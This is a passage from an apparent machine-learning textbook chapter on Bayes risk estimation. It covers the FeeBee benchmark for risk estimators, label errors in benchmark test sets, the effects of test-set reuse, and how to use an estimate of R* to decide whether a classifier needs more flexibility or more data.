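R*(ρ) = ρ/2 + (1 − ρ) R*

If the best known classifier has error E, then R*(ρ), the Bayes risk at noise level ρ, must lie between ρ/2 and ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)E. FeeBee runs the estimator at many noise levels and adds up how far its estimates fall outside this band. For lower limits on R*, a score of 1 corresponds to random guessing and 0 is best.

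On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour bounds scored 0.03 to 0.05 and a kernel density estimate scored 0.36. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, no method scored below 0.29. No method was best for both the lower and upper limits. These scores overstate the estimators' accuracy, because the researchers chose each method's settings and data transformation to minimise the score. The test is also weak when E is large. On Yelp reviews, where E was 27.8%, the nearest-neighbour estimator scored a perfect 0.00 although it visibly failed to follow the rising noise.

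Ushio and colleagues ran the same test on calibration methods for soft labels. On Fashion-MNIST, isotonic regression scored 0.002, while beta calibration, which assumes the distortion follows a particular formula, scored 0.09.

### Wrong labels and reused test sets

Comparing a classifier's test error with even a good estimate of R* is misleading if the test error is distorted, for example by wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then had five people check each flagged example, or a sample of them for the two largest sets. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five accepted it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, with 0.54% in CIFAR-10, 5.8% in ImageNet and 10% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches.

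Suppose a share ν of the labels in a two-class test set is wrong at random. A classifier with a risk of e on correct labels then has a measured error of ν + (1 − 2ν)e, and the Bayes risk changes by the same formula. For ν = 0.03, a risk of 0.05 becomes 0.077 and a Bayes risk of 0.02 becomes 0.049. The excess error falls only from 0.030 to 0.028 if both risks refer to the noisy labels. If the Bayes risk is estimated from clean labels and the test error from noisy ones, the excess error appears to be 0.057, nearly twice its true value. The measured generalisation gap widens in the same way when the training labels are clean and the test labels are noisy.

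Real label errors are often systematic, and a classifier can learn them. The lowest published error on CIFAR-10 is 0.3%, or 30 mistakes, which is fewer than the 54 labels that the checkers rejected, so that classifier must have predicted at least 24 of the rejected labels. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled examples, larger networks predict the wrong label more often than smaller ones do, and the corrected label less often. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of networks on ImageNet. But if the share of mislabelled examples there were six percentage points higher, the smaller ResNet-18 would beat ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

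Reusing a test set tends to make the measured gap and excess error too small because, as with validation, the best-scoring classifier tends to have a test error below its risk. If researchers compared 1,000 classifiers fixed in advance on 10,000 test examples, the earlier hold-out bound would limit the difference between test error and risk to 0.023 with 95% probability. The bound does not cover classifiers that people design after seeing earlier test results.

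In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error nearly tripled.

Sampling error on the new ImageNet set is at most about one percentage point, too little to explain the drop in accuracy, and reuse of the old test sets is probably not the main cause either. If years of tuning on those sets were to blame, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images are slightly harder, and they nearly recovered the original ImageNet accuracy by keeping only the easiest candidate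 images. Harder images may also have a higher Bayes risk, so the new errors don't prove that the old excess errors were too small. An estimate of R* from one test set doesn't carry over to another, even one built by the same recipe.

### Using an estimate to decide what to change

Excess error is the generalisation gap plus the difference between training error and the Bayes risk R*, so we can use an estimate of R* to decide which of the two to reduce.

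| Training error | Test error | Training error − R* | Gap | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.10 | 0.01 | A more flexible family, or a better search for the lowest training error |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | −0.06 to −0.04 | 0.14 | More data or less flexibility |
| 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.02 | New features, since little excess error is left |

In the second row, the training error is 0.04 to 0.06 below R*, which accounts for that much of the gap. The rest is excess error. For neural networks and ensembles, increasing flexibility well past the interpolation threshold may also reduce the excess error.

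If the range for R* is wide, it may be unclear whether a classifier is too rigid or already fitting noise. For example, both are possible if the nearest-neighbour bounds put R* between 0.053 and 0.10 and the training error is 0.08. The way to find out is to validate a larger and a smaller family of classifiers.

A rival classifier's test error is sometimes enough to show that a method is too rigid. On even against odd digits, logistic regression had a test error of 0.11, so R* is at most about that. Boutin and Coupkova's random projection method had a training error of 0.163, which is at least 0.05 above R*.

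A low R* may not be reachable with the data at hand. In the earlier example with 950 bits, R* is 0, but 900 examples are too few to find the rule, so the remedy is more data, not a change in flexibility.
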